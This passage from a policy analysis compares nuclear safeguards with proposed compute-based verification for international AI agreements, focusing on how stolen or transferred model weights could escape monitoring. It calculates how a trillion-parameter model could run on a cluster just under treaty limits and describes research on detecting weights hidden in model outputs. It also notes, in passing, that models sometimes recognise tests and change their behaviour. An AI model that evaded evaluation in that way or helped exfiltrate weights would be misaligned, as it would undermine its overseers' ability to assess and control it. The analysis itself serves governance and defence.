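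The inquiry continued after Iran stopped applying the protocol. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) assessed that three places, Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad, were part of an undeclared, structured nuclear programme until the early 2000s. In June 2025 the agency's board found that Iran's failure to cooperate over such locations since 2019 amounted to non-compliance (IAEA, 2026).

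These findings strengthen the evidence that the protocol can expose past secret activity. They provide less evidence about whether it would reveal a secret plant while a state was building it, or a shipment of parts before anyone had used them. Baker's two judgements still hold: there is no known major failure, and there has been no clear test in such cases.

The number of states with protocols has grown slowly. The IAEA counted 144 states with protocols in force on 30 June 2025, of which 138 also had comprehensive safeguards agreements. Guinea and Somalia joined in 2026, according to the *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), which would bring the totals to 146 and 140.

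For states with both agreements, the IAEA tries to reach what it calls the broader conclusion, that all nuclear material in the country is in peaceful use, with nothing undeclared. The share of these states for which it has not yet done so has stayed a little below half. Baker noted that the agency was still working on 60 of 132 in 2021. Before the pandemic it was 62 of 131. The IAEA counted 61 of 137 for 2024, and the European Union gives 63 for 2025, alongside 75 states that had received the conclusion.

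For dozens of countries with protocols, the IAEA cannot yet give the assurance that the protocol was designed to provide. Leaving an evaluation open does not mean the IAEA is accusing the country of wrongdoing. Morocco, whose protocol took effect in 2011, received its first broader conclusion only in 2024. Ukraine went without one for 2025 because inspectors could not verify some of its declared material during the war, though they found no sign of a weapons programme.

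The clean record also reflects which states adopt the Additional Protocol. The NPT requires a comprehensive safeguards agreement but, as most governments read it, not the protocol. At the end of 2024, 47 states had the agreement without the protocol, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*. A government that plans to buy a secret plant has a strong reason to stay outside the protocol, as Syria did while it was building al-Kibar.

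## What compute-based AI verification would see of a transferred model

Most proposals for checking compliance with an AI agreement start from the specialised chips that large training runs need. If inspectors knew where every AI chip was and what it was running, they would know about every large training run. This approach is called compute-based verification.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a full draft agreement with fifteen articles. Its authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which is concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. They want to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every intellectual task, until it can be done safely. The United States and China would lead the coalition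 that enforces the agreement, though the authors acknowledged that neither government was worried enough to sign it in 2025.

### Limits on training runs and chips

The draft's main limits are on the number of operations in a training run. The last column gives the authors' estimate of how long a run would take on 16 Nvidia H100 chips running at half their theoretical speed.

| Size of training run | Rule | Time on 16 H100s |
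|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed | Up to 7.3 days |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve it | 7.3 days to 2 years |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned | More than 2 years |

A lower cap of 10^23 FLOP applies to further training of existing models. These limits are strict compared with the roughly 3×10^24 FLOP it took to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the leading edge in August 2025.

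To enforce the limits, governments first have to find the chips that already exist. Each government has 120 days to locate every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents and bring it into a declared, monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would own that many. The deadline looks optimistic, because the paper's timetable allows two years to find the smallest of these clusters. Governments would search using sales records, satellite images, electricity data and interviews.

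Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to a declared site. This is feasible because the supply chain is narrow. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print their finest circuits. Governments would give 14 days' notice before anyone moved AI chips and would update their registers of clusters at least every 90 days. Broken chips would still be counted until officials certified their destruction. The IAEA accounts for uranium and plutonium in a similar way.

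Finally, inspectors would check what the declared chips were running. They could install cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and have operators declare their work, then rerun some of it to check the declarations. A simpler method is to limit network speed. With 2025 techniques, chips that train a model together exchange much more data than chips that run one, so slow cables would permit inference but prevent training.

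The limit of 16 was chosen largely with training in mind. A cluster that small would need at least about two years to reach the banned level, so it was judged safe for governments to leave unmonitored.

### What eight proposals cover

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, July 2026) compares the measures in eight proposals, including the MIRI draft, and sorts them into 34 categories under three tasks. Fifteen categories keep monitored chips from being used to break the rules, for example through inspectors or limits on network speed. Eleven bring newly made chips under monitoring, and eight help find hidden ones. The paper lists even the measures that rely on people, such as protecting whistleblowers, as ways to locate chips.

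None of the 34 categories concerns model weights. But Koopmanschap and Barten chose to study only hardware, so their list can't show that the proposals ignore weights.

At least one of the eight does discuss them. Scher and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that inspectors must know about every running copy of a model to check how it is used. Their most promising solution is to keep the weights inside a few closely monitored data centres. They rate this as moderately feasible after one to five years of work, and list protecting weights from theft among the jobs governments must start early.

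*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) has the narrower aim of detecting two violations, unauthorised training and unauthorised data centres, and describes ten ways to do so. Neither violation covers acquiring a finished model. For instance, banks would flag unusual purchases of AI hardware, and customs officials would look for surges in chip imports. A government that bought model weights might leave a trail of payments, but the banks would not be looking for that kind of purchase.

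The MIRI draft has no article on the transfer or theft of model weights. Article VI restricts the transfer of chips and of the machines that make them, and the draft cites the NPT's ban on transferring nuclear weapons as a precedent. It thus uses a ban on transferring a finished product to justify restrictions on transferring the means of production, but proposes no equivalent ban for finished models.

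A few provisions come close to covering transfer, but they protect weights mainly where the coalition handles them. Inspectors may not take data or storage devices out of a training site. The coalition's technical staff can demand a copy of any model trained under their supervision, but they must keep it secure, and their tests do not give other governments access to it. A country that leaves the agreement must help certify that it will be unable to run dangerous systems.

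Article I forbids a country to deploy superintelligence "by any means", which would cover a stolen copy. But the draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and a model that was very good at cyberattacks might fall well short of that definition. On a plain reading, a country that acquired such a model from abroad and ran it would break no express rule unless it used the model for restricted AI research. The NPT, by contrast, forbids a country to accept a bomb, though inspectors have trouble checking whether one has.

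### The arithmetic of a copied model

Suppose the developer outside the agreement in the earlier example used 5×10^26 FLOP to train its model, which is 500 times the MIRI limit. At the speed the authors assume, 100,000 H100s would take about 58 days to train it, while an unmonitored cluster of 16 would take about 1,000 years. The chip limit would therefore work very well against a party trying to train this model in secret on one small cluster.

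Suppose a party to the agreement obtains a copy of the model. The draft defines a training run as a process that adjusts a model's parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights. Copying the model or running it, for however long, doesn't adjust its parameters, so neither adds to the recipient's training compute total, even though training the model abroad took 5×10^26 FLOP.

The original training might even be legal under some of the other proposals. Koopmanschap and Barten found limits on total training compute in four of the eight. The strictest is MIRI's, and another bans runs above 10^25 FLOP. The remaining two ban runs above 10^27 FLOP and require a licence above 10^25, so a licensed developer might be allowed to train this model. Records kept under the agreement could then cover the training completely and accurately without showing where the weights went afterwards.

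The recipient still needs enough chips to run the model. For inference at a useful speed, the weights normally have to fit in the chips' own fast memory, which is 80 GB on each H100 in MIRI's calculation. The memory needed for a model with 1.05 trillion parameters depends on how precisely the recipient stores each one.

| Bytes per parameter | Size of the weights | H100s needed to hold them |
|---|---|---|
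| 2 | 2.1 TB | 27 |
| 1 | 1.05 TB | 14 |
| 0.5 | 0.525 TB | 7 |

Stored at one byte each, the weights fit on 16 H100s, which together have 1.28 TB of memory. That leaves about 230 GB for the data the model needs while it answers requests. The rule covers only clusters above the limit, so it would not cover this one, which is exactly at the limit.

This result assumes that the recipient has the software to run the model and that the model still works well when stored at one byte per parameter. It also assumes that the spare memory is enough for the intended use, which is more likely with a few users than with thousands. But a model with five times as many parameters would need at least 66 H100s at the same precision, so the recipient would have to declare the cluster or hide it.

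The draft originally limited only a cluster's computing capacity. In April 2026, MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* extended the rule to any cluster with more than 1,280 GB of fast memory, to make it harder to spread a secret training run across many small sites. The change also affects inference, because an owner could otherwise have used chips with unusually large memories to hold a bigger model without exceeding the computing limit. But 1.05 TB is below the memory limit too.

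Scher and colleagues say the coalition might later have to lower the threshold, perhaps to 8 H100-equivalents. If the memory limit fell in proportion, to 640 GB, it would cover the one-byte version of this model but not the half-byte version. Lower limits are also harder to enforce, and Scher and colleagues think clusters of fewer than 100 chips may already be quite difficult to find.

### The authors' reply

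Scher and colleagues designed their agreement to take effect before anyone has trained a dangerous model. If it succeeds, there will be no such model to steal. They say that once a model exists that could cause catastrophic harm through inference, governments must control inference as well as training. Their draft focuses on preventing training, and they say controls on inference would have to be more invasive.

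They also have a practical reason for this order. They think inspectors can check whether someone is creating a new model much more easily than whether an existing one is doing dangerous work, and they are unsure how hard the second task would be. In August 2025, they thought the models that existed then did not obviously seem capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence substantially, but they expect monitoring to become harder the longer AI advances without an agreement.

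They accept that people will go on copying and using some powerful models. By their count, 50 to 100 existing models had taken more than 10^24 FLOP to train by mid-2025. Developers had published the weights of many of these, and the authors do not think anyone could feasibly stop their use. The draft restricts only how much further training these models may receive.

This is a sensible design for an agreement that nearly every country joins in time. If nobody trains a model anywhere near the dangerous level, a thief gains little by copying one. The weakness appears if the agreement partly fails, for example because some countries stay outside it or a state runs a secret project. The proposed responses are to deny outsiders chips and impose sanctions, and as a last resort to sabotage or bomb data centres. An attack could destroy the chips that trained a model, but not a copy already taken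 to another country.

How much this matters depends on what an agreement is for. An agreement to prevent the first superintelligence can reasonably focus mostly on monitoring training. A rule like Baker's example, which would stop training once a model became too good at cyberattacks, concerns models that might exist much sooner, so inspectors might have to deal with transferred weights from the start.

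### What the monitoring would still pick up

A recipient would need far more than 16 chips to run many copies of the model or serve millions of people. It could put the chips in a declared data centre, where inspectors would see heavy inference. But they might not recognise it as a violation, because the draft's checks mainly distinguish training new models from running existing ones, and a transferred model would look like an existing one. If the coalition required the operator to declare its work, inspectors might discover a false declaration by rerunning part of that work. If the operator named the model honestly, no article in the draft would require inspectors to ask how the country had obtained it.

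The recipient could instead hide its data centre, which becomes harder as the centre grows. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find a site with about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is trying to hide it. Such a site draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that looks odd on a building of that size. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling units resemble those on hospitals and supermarkets. At 100, the whole installation fits in a 12-metre container.

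These estimates rest on thin evidence. The satellite figure comes from a single study, in which an image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones in its sample. Intelligence agencies may do better, but 10,000 chips is 625 times the 16 in the example. Koopmanschap and Barten worry that better algorithms and hardware will gradually reduce the number of chips needed to break an agreement, until inspectors can no longer find all the sites that matter. A transfer could have the same effect at once, because the recipient needs only enough chips to run the model.

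Widespread use would also have visible effects outside the data centre. Scher and Thiergart suggest that outsiders could estimate how capable a country's AI is from its economic effects or by testing the systems the country offers to the public. Some military uses might be noticeable too, but Scher and Thiergart expect two important uses, cyber operations and the development of more AI, to be harder to detect. A government that had secretly acquired a model would probably want to use it for both, and could do so without offering it to anyone else.

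A recipient that wanted to improve the model substantially would need a bigger cluster, and inspectors at a declared site could see that its chips were training. They could miss smaller training runs. On 16 H100s, a run of 10^22 FLOP takes about a week, and the draft does not require the recipient to report it. The recipient would have to report a run of 10^23 FLOP, which would take about 73 days, but inspectors would have no equipment at the site to detect it. That run would use one five-thousandth of the compute used in the original training, so the recipient could adapt the model but could not come close to repeating the original training.

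Chip purchases would give inspectors another chance to notice a transfer. Under the MIRI draft, the coalition must approve transfers of AI chips and would by default refuse sales to countries outside the agreement. A government that had acquired a model and wanted to use it widely might order more chips than its declared projects could explain. Those orders would suggest a planned increase in computing, which could have many innocent reasons, but would not identify the model.

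A small purchase would be much less conspicuous. The draft asks governments only for "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales of chips that are not part of a larger cluster. Many existing chips are also hard to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. If each matched an H100, a million chips would be enough for 62,500 clusters of 16.

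People who know about the transfer, such as an employee who saw the weights arrive, could also report it to inspectors, who could not learn of it by counting chips. The MIRI draft offers informants protection and asylum, and its list of things to report includes hidden chips, secret data centres and banned training. Acquiring a model is not on the list, but the draft also protects anyone who reports another activity that poses a serious risk of human extinction.

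## How far the nuclear cases apply to model weights

Model weights resemble a finished bomb because their holder has nothing left to produce, but they also resemble a blueprint because they do nothing until someone loads them onto suitable chips. The choice of comparison affects how inspectors would verify an agreement, since they would count finished weapons but would detect the use of a design mainly through the equipment and material it requires.

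### A finished weapon or a design?

The argument for comparing weights to a finished weapon is that whoever holds them avoids the expense of training. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) likens training to uranium enrichment and points out that people who obtain released weights don't need the compute used to train the model. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a study of how the US government could respond to AI-related threats, includes the theft of weights among its scenarios. It quotes RAND, an American research organisation, which describes weights as the result of all the compute, processed data and improved algorithms that went into a model. In some cases, a thief could therefore use the full model "at a tiny fraction of the cost of training it".

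If weights are like finished weapons, IAEA safeguards are a poor precedent, because they cover materials and plants. Several treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union covered finished weapons. Baker describes how each side reported the number, types and locations of the weapons each treaty limited, and the other side checked the reports with satellites and inspections. He found no known major failure in the strongest of these systems. An AI agreement could similarly require each government to declare which powerful models it holds and where.

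But those treaties relied on each missile being a large object in one place. If an inspector counted even one more missile than the other side had declared, that was a violation. A government that declared two copies of a model could keep a third on a storage drive in a safe, and the declared copies would still pass every inspection.

Model weights can be copied, which makes them more like a nuclear design than nuclear material. Members of the Khan network copied centrifuge drawings onto CDs, and nobody can tell from an original how many copies exist. Weights also depend on scarce hardware. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes four institutions for governing the most advanced AI, all of which offer access to advanced chips as a main incentive to take part. He says developers need these chips for large-scale inference as well as for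 the largest training runs. On this view, inspectors who can monitor the chips don't need to find the weights, much as they could hope to catch a state with a stolen bomb design when it tried to produce the uranium.

This comparison is imperfect because model weights take much less work to use than centrifuge drawings. A country with drawings of the P-2 centrifuge had to make steel rotors that neither Libya's suppliers nor Iran's contractor managed to make. A recipient of weights needs chips that companies already sell, and about 14 of them may be enough to hold a model with a trillion parameters.

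Belfield also likens guarding against copied models to guarding against the diversion of low-enriched uranium and plutonium. The comparison is partly right, because a recipient can process weights further by fine-tuning the model (training it a little more on a small set of examples). According to the Centre for Future Generations' *AI governance challenges part 3*, Stanford researchers spent under $600 in March 2023 to turn Meta's LLaMA model into a new one called Alpaca. But inspectors can weigh uranium to find out whether some is missing, and this doesn't work for model weights because copying them leaves the original in place.

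*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that weights are closer to encryption than to centrifuges, because people can distribute them instantly as files. It concludes that governments should rely less on restricting distribution and more on rules built into the chips. Yet one of its proposed rules would tie each of the most capable models to approved installations, so that nobody could run an unauthorised copy. This would make models countable again, like missiles, but only on chips with the necessary security features. The paper accepts that older chips without them would stay in use for years.

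Model weights are most like a weapon design that arrives ready to use. Inspectors could not rely on a register of models, because copies are easy to hide, or on chip monitoring, because small-scale use needs few chips. This strengthens the case for Scher and Thiergart's proposal to confine weights to a few data centres, though other countries would need to be able to verify that those centres are secure, including against insiders.

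### How a copied model is harder to contain

In the nuclear cases, outsiders had years to discover a transfer. Iran first tested a centrifuge with uranium gas 12 years after it got its first drawings, and Libya never finished a cascade. But a government that already has the chips and software can use a copied model as soon as it runs, which leaves far less time to notice and intervene.

A complete copy of a weights file also works as well as the original, whereas the network had to replace some of the centrifuge parts it sold to Iran because they were of poor quality. The theft of drawings from Urenco is a better guide than the sale of machines to Libya, because it left the originals in place, as copying weights does.

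Models can also reach far more recipients. The Khan network had three known foreign customers in 16 years. In February 2023, Meta let researchers apply for the weights of LLaMA. The Centre for Future Generations reports that within a week, users had posted them on several websites in breach of Meta's terms. The centre considers such spread irreversible. When the Stanford researchers took Alpaca offline because of safety concerns, the instructions for recreating it stayed available.

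Inspectors in Iran could link centrifuge parts to Pakistan because the metal had picked up particles of Pakistani uranium. A weights file carries no such physical residue, and the Centre for Future Generations thinks tracing a model's spread might be practically impossible. Weights can be copied exactly, so a match between the recipient's file and the developer's would be stronger evidence of origin than any uranium particle. But investigators would first have to obtain the recipient's file, which the recipient could have altered by further training.

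The developer also can no longer see how people use the model. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Anthropic banned and reported accounts that were misusing its Claude models, and found evidence of use that could support the development of biological weapons. It could do this partly because it runs the models itself. Someone who has the weights can run the model on their own computers and remove its safeguards.

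### How a copied model is less useful than a centrifuge plant

A stolen model loses value as newer ones appear. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that the compute used to train leading models has doubled about every six months. At that rate, the newest models two years after a theft would have taken 16 times as much compute to train as the stolen one. Centrifuge designs become outdated much more slowly. The P-1, a 1970s design, was still the basis of Iran's first enrichment plant. But an old model could also remain dangerous to hospitals or power companies whose defences had not kept up.

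Free alternatives also reduce what a thief gains. The Chinese company Moonshot has published the weights of its model Kimi K3. According to CBS News, Moonshot says the model trails Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models overall but outperforms some advanced closed models at certain tasks, such as rebuilding software projects from scratch. If those claims are right, a government that stole a slightly better model would gain only the difference in capability. This would not help inspectors much, because governments could then acquire a capable model legally.

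A recipient that wants to use the model widely may depend on fewer suppliers than Khan's customers did. Belfield notes that each of the dual-use goods controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three. The Khan network could move work between countries, but a government that was refused advanced chips would have much less choice, unless it already owned enough of them.

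Running a model also takes skilled staff, but this is probably a weaker obstacle than it was for centrifuges. Libya's engineers had no practical training in running centrifuges, whereas many organisations already run published models on their own hardware. Adapting the most advanced model to unfamiliar chips could still be difficult without the developer's software or advice. *AI Emergency Preparedness* repeats RAND's caveat that a thief could make full use of the stolen weights only in some cases.

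The largest difference is that possessing weights does not give a country the means to train a better model, whereas a country with a working centrifuge plant can keep producing enriched uranium and can copy its own machines. Belfield estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4 took 2×10^25 FLOP, 10,000 times as much as GPT-2, and considers another 10,000-fold increase possible by 2030. A run of that size would take tens of millions of H100-equivalents, 5 gigawatts of power and hundreds of billions of dollars in investment. A country that stole weights would not have these resources unless it was already a major AI power.

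This limit depends on large training runs remaining necessary. Belfield acknowledges that better algorithms, or ways to spread training over many sites, would weaken his proposals. A thief could also use the stolen model to help with AI research or to generate examples for training another model. Stanford researchers used the second method on a small scale when they made Alpaca by fine-tuning LLaMA on text generated by an OpenAI model. Such shortcuts would help a thief catch up, but they would not supply the chips for a much larger training run.

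### Theft from a victim and supply by an ally

Stealing weights from a developer resembles Khan's theft from Urenco. A state that passes weights to an ally is more like Khan's network selling to Libya, because the supplier wants the recipient to succeed. China's help to Pakistan in the 1980s is an even closer match, because no private dealers were involved.

| | Theft from an unwitting developer | Supply by a willing state |
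|---|---|---|
| Nuclear case | Urenco to Khan | Khan's network to Libya |
| Who has a reason to prevent it | The developer and its government | Mainly other governments |
| Help after the transfer | None from the developer | Software, training and newer models |
| Who might raise the alarm | The developer, if it notices | An informant or foreign intelligence |

Better security at the developer can prevent theft. Belfield reported in September 2024 that no AI company had reached the third of RAND's five security levels. A company at that level could probably stop criminal gangs and insiders such as Khan.

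A victim may also have reasons to keep quiet. The Dutch were slow to tell their British partners about Khan's theft, and an AI company that lost its most valuable product might worry about how its customers and investors would react. Any delay could do more harm than it did in the 1970s, because Pakistan still needed foreign steel and electrical equipment for years after the theft, which gave governments further chances to slow it down.

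Locks and background checks at the developer do not stop a government that has decided to share the model. That government can also spare its ally many of the disadvantages a thief would face by sending engineers, and a newer model when the old one falls behind. It could instead keep the weights at home and let its ally use the model over a network, so inspectors in the ally's country would find no copy of them.

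Intelligence services would probably find a transfer of model weights between two governments harder to detect than the sale to Libya. That sale relied on a network of dealers, workshops and ships, each of which gave the CIA and its British partners a chance to discover it. Two governments could pass a file between them without commercial middlemen, and very few people would need to know.

A thief can also become a supplier, as Khan did. In a thesis summarised in the Federation of American Scientists' *A Study of the AQ Khan Network*, Christopher Clary calls the result the most severe loss of control over nuclear technology ever. Pakistan took about a decade to turn stolen designs into something Khan could sell, but a thief could sell copied weights immediately. Weights can also leak after a developer knowingly shares them. LLaMA's weights appeared on public websites after Meta gave researchers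 access. Sharing weights with an ally therefore adds another place from which they can leak.

### Is the IAEA a good model for an AI agency?

Belfield proposes an International AI Agency with inspectors and common standards, and replies to three objections to modeling it on the IAEA. One objection is that governments do not agree on the dangers of AI the way they agreed on the dangers of nuclear technology in 1957. He answers that the main powers already accept that advanced AI could threaten national security, and that independent tests of models will provide better evidence. He concedes that scientists have not reached a consensus.

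Another objection is that AI is intangible software, whereas nuclear material is physical. Belfield accepts this for the trained model but not for the training, which requires very expensive equipment and a great deal of energy. Inspectors could therefore monitor a training run much as they monitor centrifuge enrichment. Ansari similarly argues that compute is easier to govern than trained models because outsiders can detect it, governments can deny access to it, and inspectors can measure it. These are good replies for monitoring training, but the objection still holds for transfer because the recipient of a trained model does no training.

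*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) argues that inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes, but no comparable measurement exists for what an AI model can do. A test can show that a model has a dangerous ability but cannot prove that it lacks one, and recent models sometimes recognise a test and change their behaviour. Evaluators may also struggle to judge a system that exceeds human experts, a difficulty nuclear inspectors do not face with centrifuges. Rost concludes that unless an AI agency solves this measurement problem, it will copy the IAEA's institutions without the physical measurements they depend on.

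This is a serious problem for a rule like Baker's limit on cyberattack ability. It matters less for a ban on accepting foreign models, since inspectors would have to establish where a model came from, not everything it could do. Rost also overstates how certain nuclear inspection is. Inspectors can count the centrifuges in halls they are allowed to enter, but they do not know how many Iran has made since 2021.

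The remaining objection is that the IAEA has failed. Belfield replies that most assessments judge it remarkably successful at building agreement on safeguards, promoting nuclear energy and monitoring for non-compliance. That answer is too general to address Iraq, Iran or Libya, but Baker discusses such cases more directly. He accepts that inspectors missed undeclared facilities, but writes that the weapons programmes involved were all discovered or abandoned before they produced a weapon. He also points out that all the strongest nuclear verification systems replaced weaker ones. For instance, inspections first covered only research reactors and were later extended to all of a state's nuclear facilities.

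Baker's defence is partly persuasive, but it counts programmes as "discovered" whether inspectors, intelligence services or exiles found them. It also depends on the programmes having been slow enough for someone to expose them before they produced a weapon. Governments could build an AI agency gradually, as they did the IAEA, but while it was still learning to detect transfers, it might miss one that took an afternoon.

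Ansari argues that governance equipment on chips should reveal tampering, as IAEA verification does, but need not be tamper-proof. Such equipment would help inspectors trust a record of what the chips had done, but it would not help them find a model on chips they were not monitoring.

### Errors about the nuclear record

Some proposals for AI verification credit inspectors with discoveries that others made. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to halt large training runs worldwide and takes the IAEA as one of its models. It lists among the agency's successes "uncovering Iran's undeclared enrichment facilities" and plutonium production in the early 2000s. But an exiled opposition group made the enrichment site at Natanz public, and the IAEA established afterwards what Iran had built and where it had got the technology.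 The plutonium Iran had produced amounted to about 100 milligrams.

Al Ramiah and colleagues also write that discrepancies the IAEA found in North Korea's declarations led the country to withdraw from the NPT. North Korea did give notice of withdrawal after inspectors found the discrepancies, but it suspended that notice and left only in 2003, after the dispute over enrichment that the inspectors had not detected.

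The mistake about Iran matters because Al Ramiah and colleagues want their AI verification system to mirror the IAEA's. They propose identity checks on cloud customers, tracking of chips and components, audits of data centres, and possibly satellite and energy monitoring to find unauthorised training. A government that believed inspectors had found Natanz unaided might expect these measures to expose a secret project without tips from intelligence services or informants.

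Other errors are smaller. Rost writes that the IAEA's methods evolved after "Libya's clandestine enrichment", but Libya never completed an enrichment cascade, and the Additional Protocol dates from 1997, six years before Libya's programme became public. Belfield likens agreed methods for testing AI models to IAEA safeguards "for assessing nuclear safety", but the IAEA handles reactor safety separately from safeguards. The distinction matters for AI too, because an agency could test every declared model for safety without noticing that one had come from another country.

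## What AI verification would need in order to cover transfer

An AI agreement that covered transfer would first need a rule against accepting a forbidden model, just as the NPT forbids a state to accept a bomb. Governments would then need a way to detect violations. Many of the nuclear remedies now have partial counterparts for AI, at least on paper, but most of these serve other purposes, such as protecting trade secrets or checking what declared chips are doing.

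### Securing the weights

Each of RAND's five security levels describes the most capable attacker a developer could probably stop. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) summarises the levels.

| Level | What the developer could probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Most opportunistic attacks by professionals |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
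| 4 | Most standard operations by the leading state-level attackers |
| 5 | Plausibly, most of those attackers' top-priority operations |

Protection against a determined government requires the fourth or fifth level, well above where Belfield found AI companies in 2024.

The main technical protections are still unfinished. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts which security work mattered most. Their top answer was a national strategy to deter foreign governments from stealing or sabotaging AI systems. Their top ten also included confidential computing, in which a sealed-off part of the hardware handles the weights so that other software on the machine can't read them. Another of the ten was a tamper-resistant module for holding weights, which engineers have yet to design and build. Several of the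 paper's authors work for firms that sell AI security services, a conflict of interest that they disclose.

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to protect the models and the computers that hold them. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply, and Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, find that it demands extensive cybersecurity measures. They also warn that governments struggle to provide the expertise and money for enforcement. The Act applies to models that companies put on the EU market, so it would not cover a model that a foreign government kept for itself.

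### Noticing a leak

A developer might notice stolen weights leaving its servers. Rinberg and colleagues consider a thief who controls a server that runs the model and hides pieces of the weights in the model's ordinary answers.

Their defence relies on a model's answers being largely reproducible. An answer depends on the user's request, the weights and a series of random numbers that the software generates from a known starting value. A separate, trusted computer can rerun the model with the same inputs and estimate how likely each word of the recorded answer was. Small differences between machines change a few words even when nobody is cheating, so the researchers measured this normal variation. To avoid detection, a thief has to hide the stolen data within it.

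In tests on a 30-billion-parameter model, this check cut the information a thief could hide to less than 0.5 percent of the traffic, with a false-alarm rate below 1 percent. Suppose the weights take up 1,000 GB and the servers send out the same amount in answers each day. Without the check, a thief might take all the weights in a day. The check would limit the thief to 5 GB a day, so the theft would take at least 200 days. By then, at the growth rate Ansari reports, the newest models would have taken about twice as much compute to train as the stolen one.

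The method is promising, but the tests covered only models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, far smaller than the trillion-parameter model in the earlier example. The method also covers only one route, so it would not detect a thief who took a backup or broke into the computers where the developer builds its models. It would not help against a developer that had decided to share its weights, because the developer runs the check.

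### Reporting a theft

A developer that notices a theft still has to tell someone, and it might delay, as the Dutch did over Khan.

The closest counterpart to a reporting duty is again in Europe. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents to the AI Office. The code of practice counts the theft of weights as a serious cybersecurity breach and gives developers five days to report it. But the AI Office is a European regulator, not an international inspectorate, and it has no duty to warn every country that might face the stolen model.

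According to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, the leading American developers have asked Congress for protection from competition law so that they can warn one another about theft and cooperate against it. The institute would grant this protection only to companies that agree to regularly publish the weights of some capable models, once those models pass independent risk tests. This arrangement would help prevent secret transfers by making it routine to release some models publicly. That may suit American industry, but it would complicate an agreement meant to limit who has powerful models.

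Experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked trusted systems for sharing incident reports and threat intelligence second in importance. Such systems would be valuable, but a reporting duty depends on the victim noticing the theft, and a government that has secretly given a model to an ally will not report the transfer.

### Export controls on weights

The United States has tried twice to control the export of advanced models. In January 2025, the Biden administration's Commerce Department issued a rule requiring a licence to export the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, unless the weights were already public. In May 2025, shortly before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule.

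The second attempt was narrower but had immediate effects. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. According to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026), Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for every customer worldwide. A government can evidently cut off access quickly while the developer still controls the only copies. Khawam points out that the developer loses that control once the weights are public.

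In October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed banning the export of AI tools that could attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets, according to Ding and Anderson in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. Language models that officials consider "world-leading" could also face limits on deployment overseas. Alibaba has already withheld the weights of its latest flagship model, although its earlier models were among the most downloaded in the world.

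Licensing also faces a legal obstacle in the United States, where courts may treat weights as speech protected by the First Amendment. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question open and recommends that any licensing scheme include safeguards for speech in case courts do treat weights this way.

Export controls work best on companies that want to obey the law. They let prosecutors charge an employee who sells weights abroad, but thieves would bypass the licensing process. A closer counterpart to the Additional Protocol would require governments to report each licensed transfer to an international body, which could then ask the recipient where it keeps the model and who can use it. This would help inspectors track authorised copies, but smuggled copies would be missing from both countries' reports, as smuggled centrifuge parts were.

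Controls on computing could still make a stolen model less useful, though a country that has the weights but too few chips might rent computing power abroad. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) that the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers on 16 November 2026, and that China objected.

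### Registering and recognising models

If inspectors could tell which model was running on a chip, they could check it against a list of models the country was allowed to have. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) describes three tools that could help.

- A model registry would record who created each model, how evaluators had tested it and how much compute had gone into it. It would identify the model by a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the weights.
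- Fingerprint checks would show which model a chip held in its memory at a particular moment.
- A tenancy ledger would be a log, kept by the chip itself, of every model loaded onto it and when.

The registry could count the compute used to train a copied model, which the MIRI draft fails to do. Harack and colleagues would count the whole training process, including the training of any earlier models the developer built on. A model that took 5×10^26 FLOP to train would keep that figure in the registry wherever it was moved or copied.

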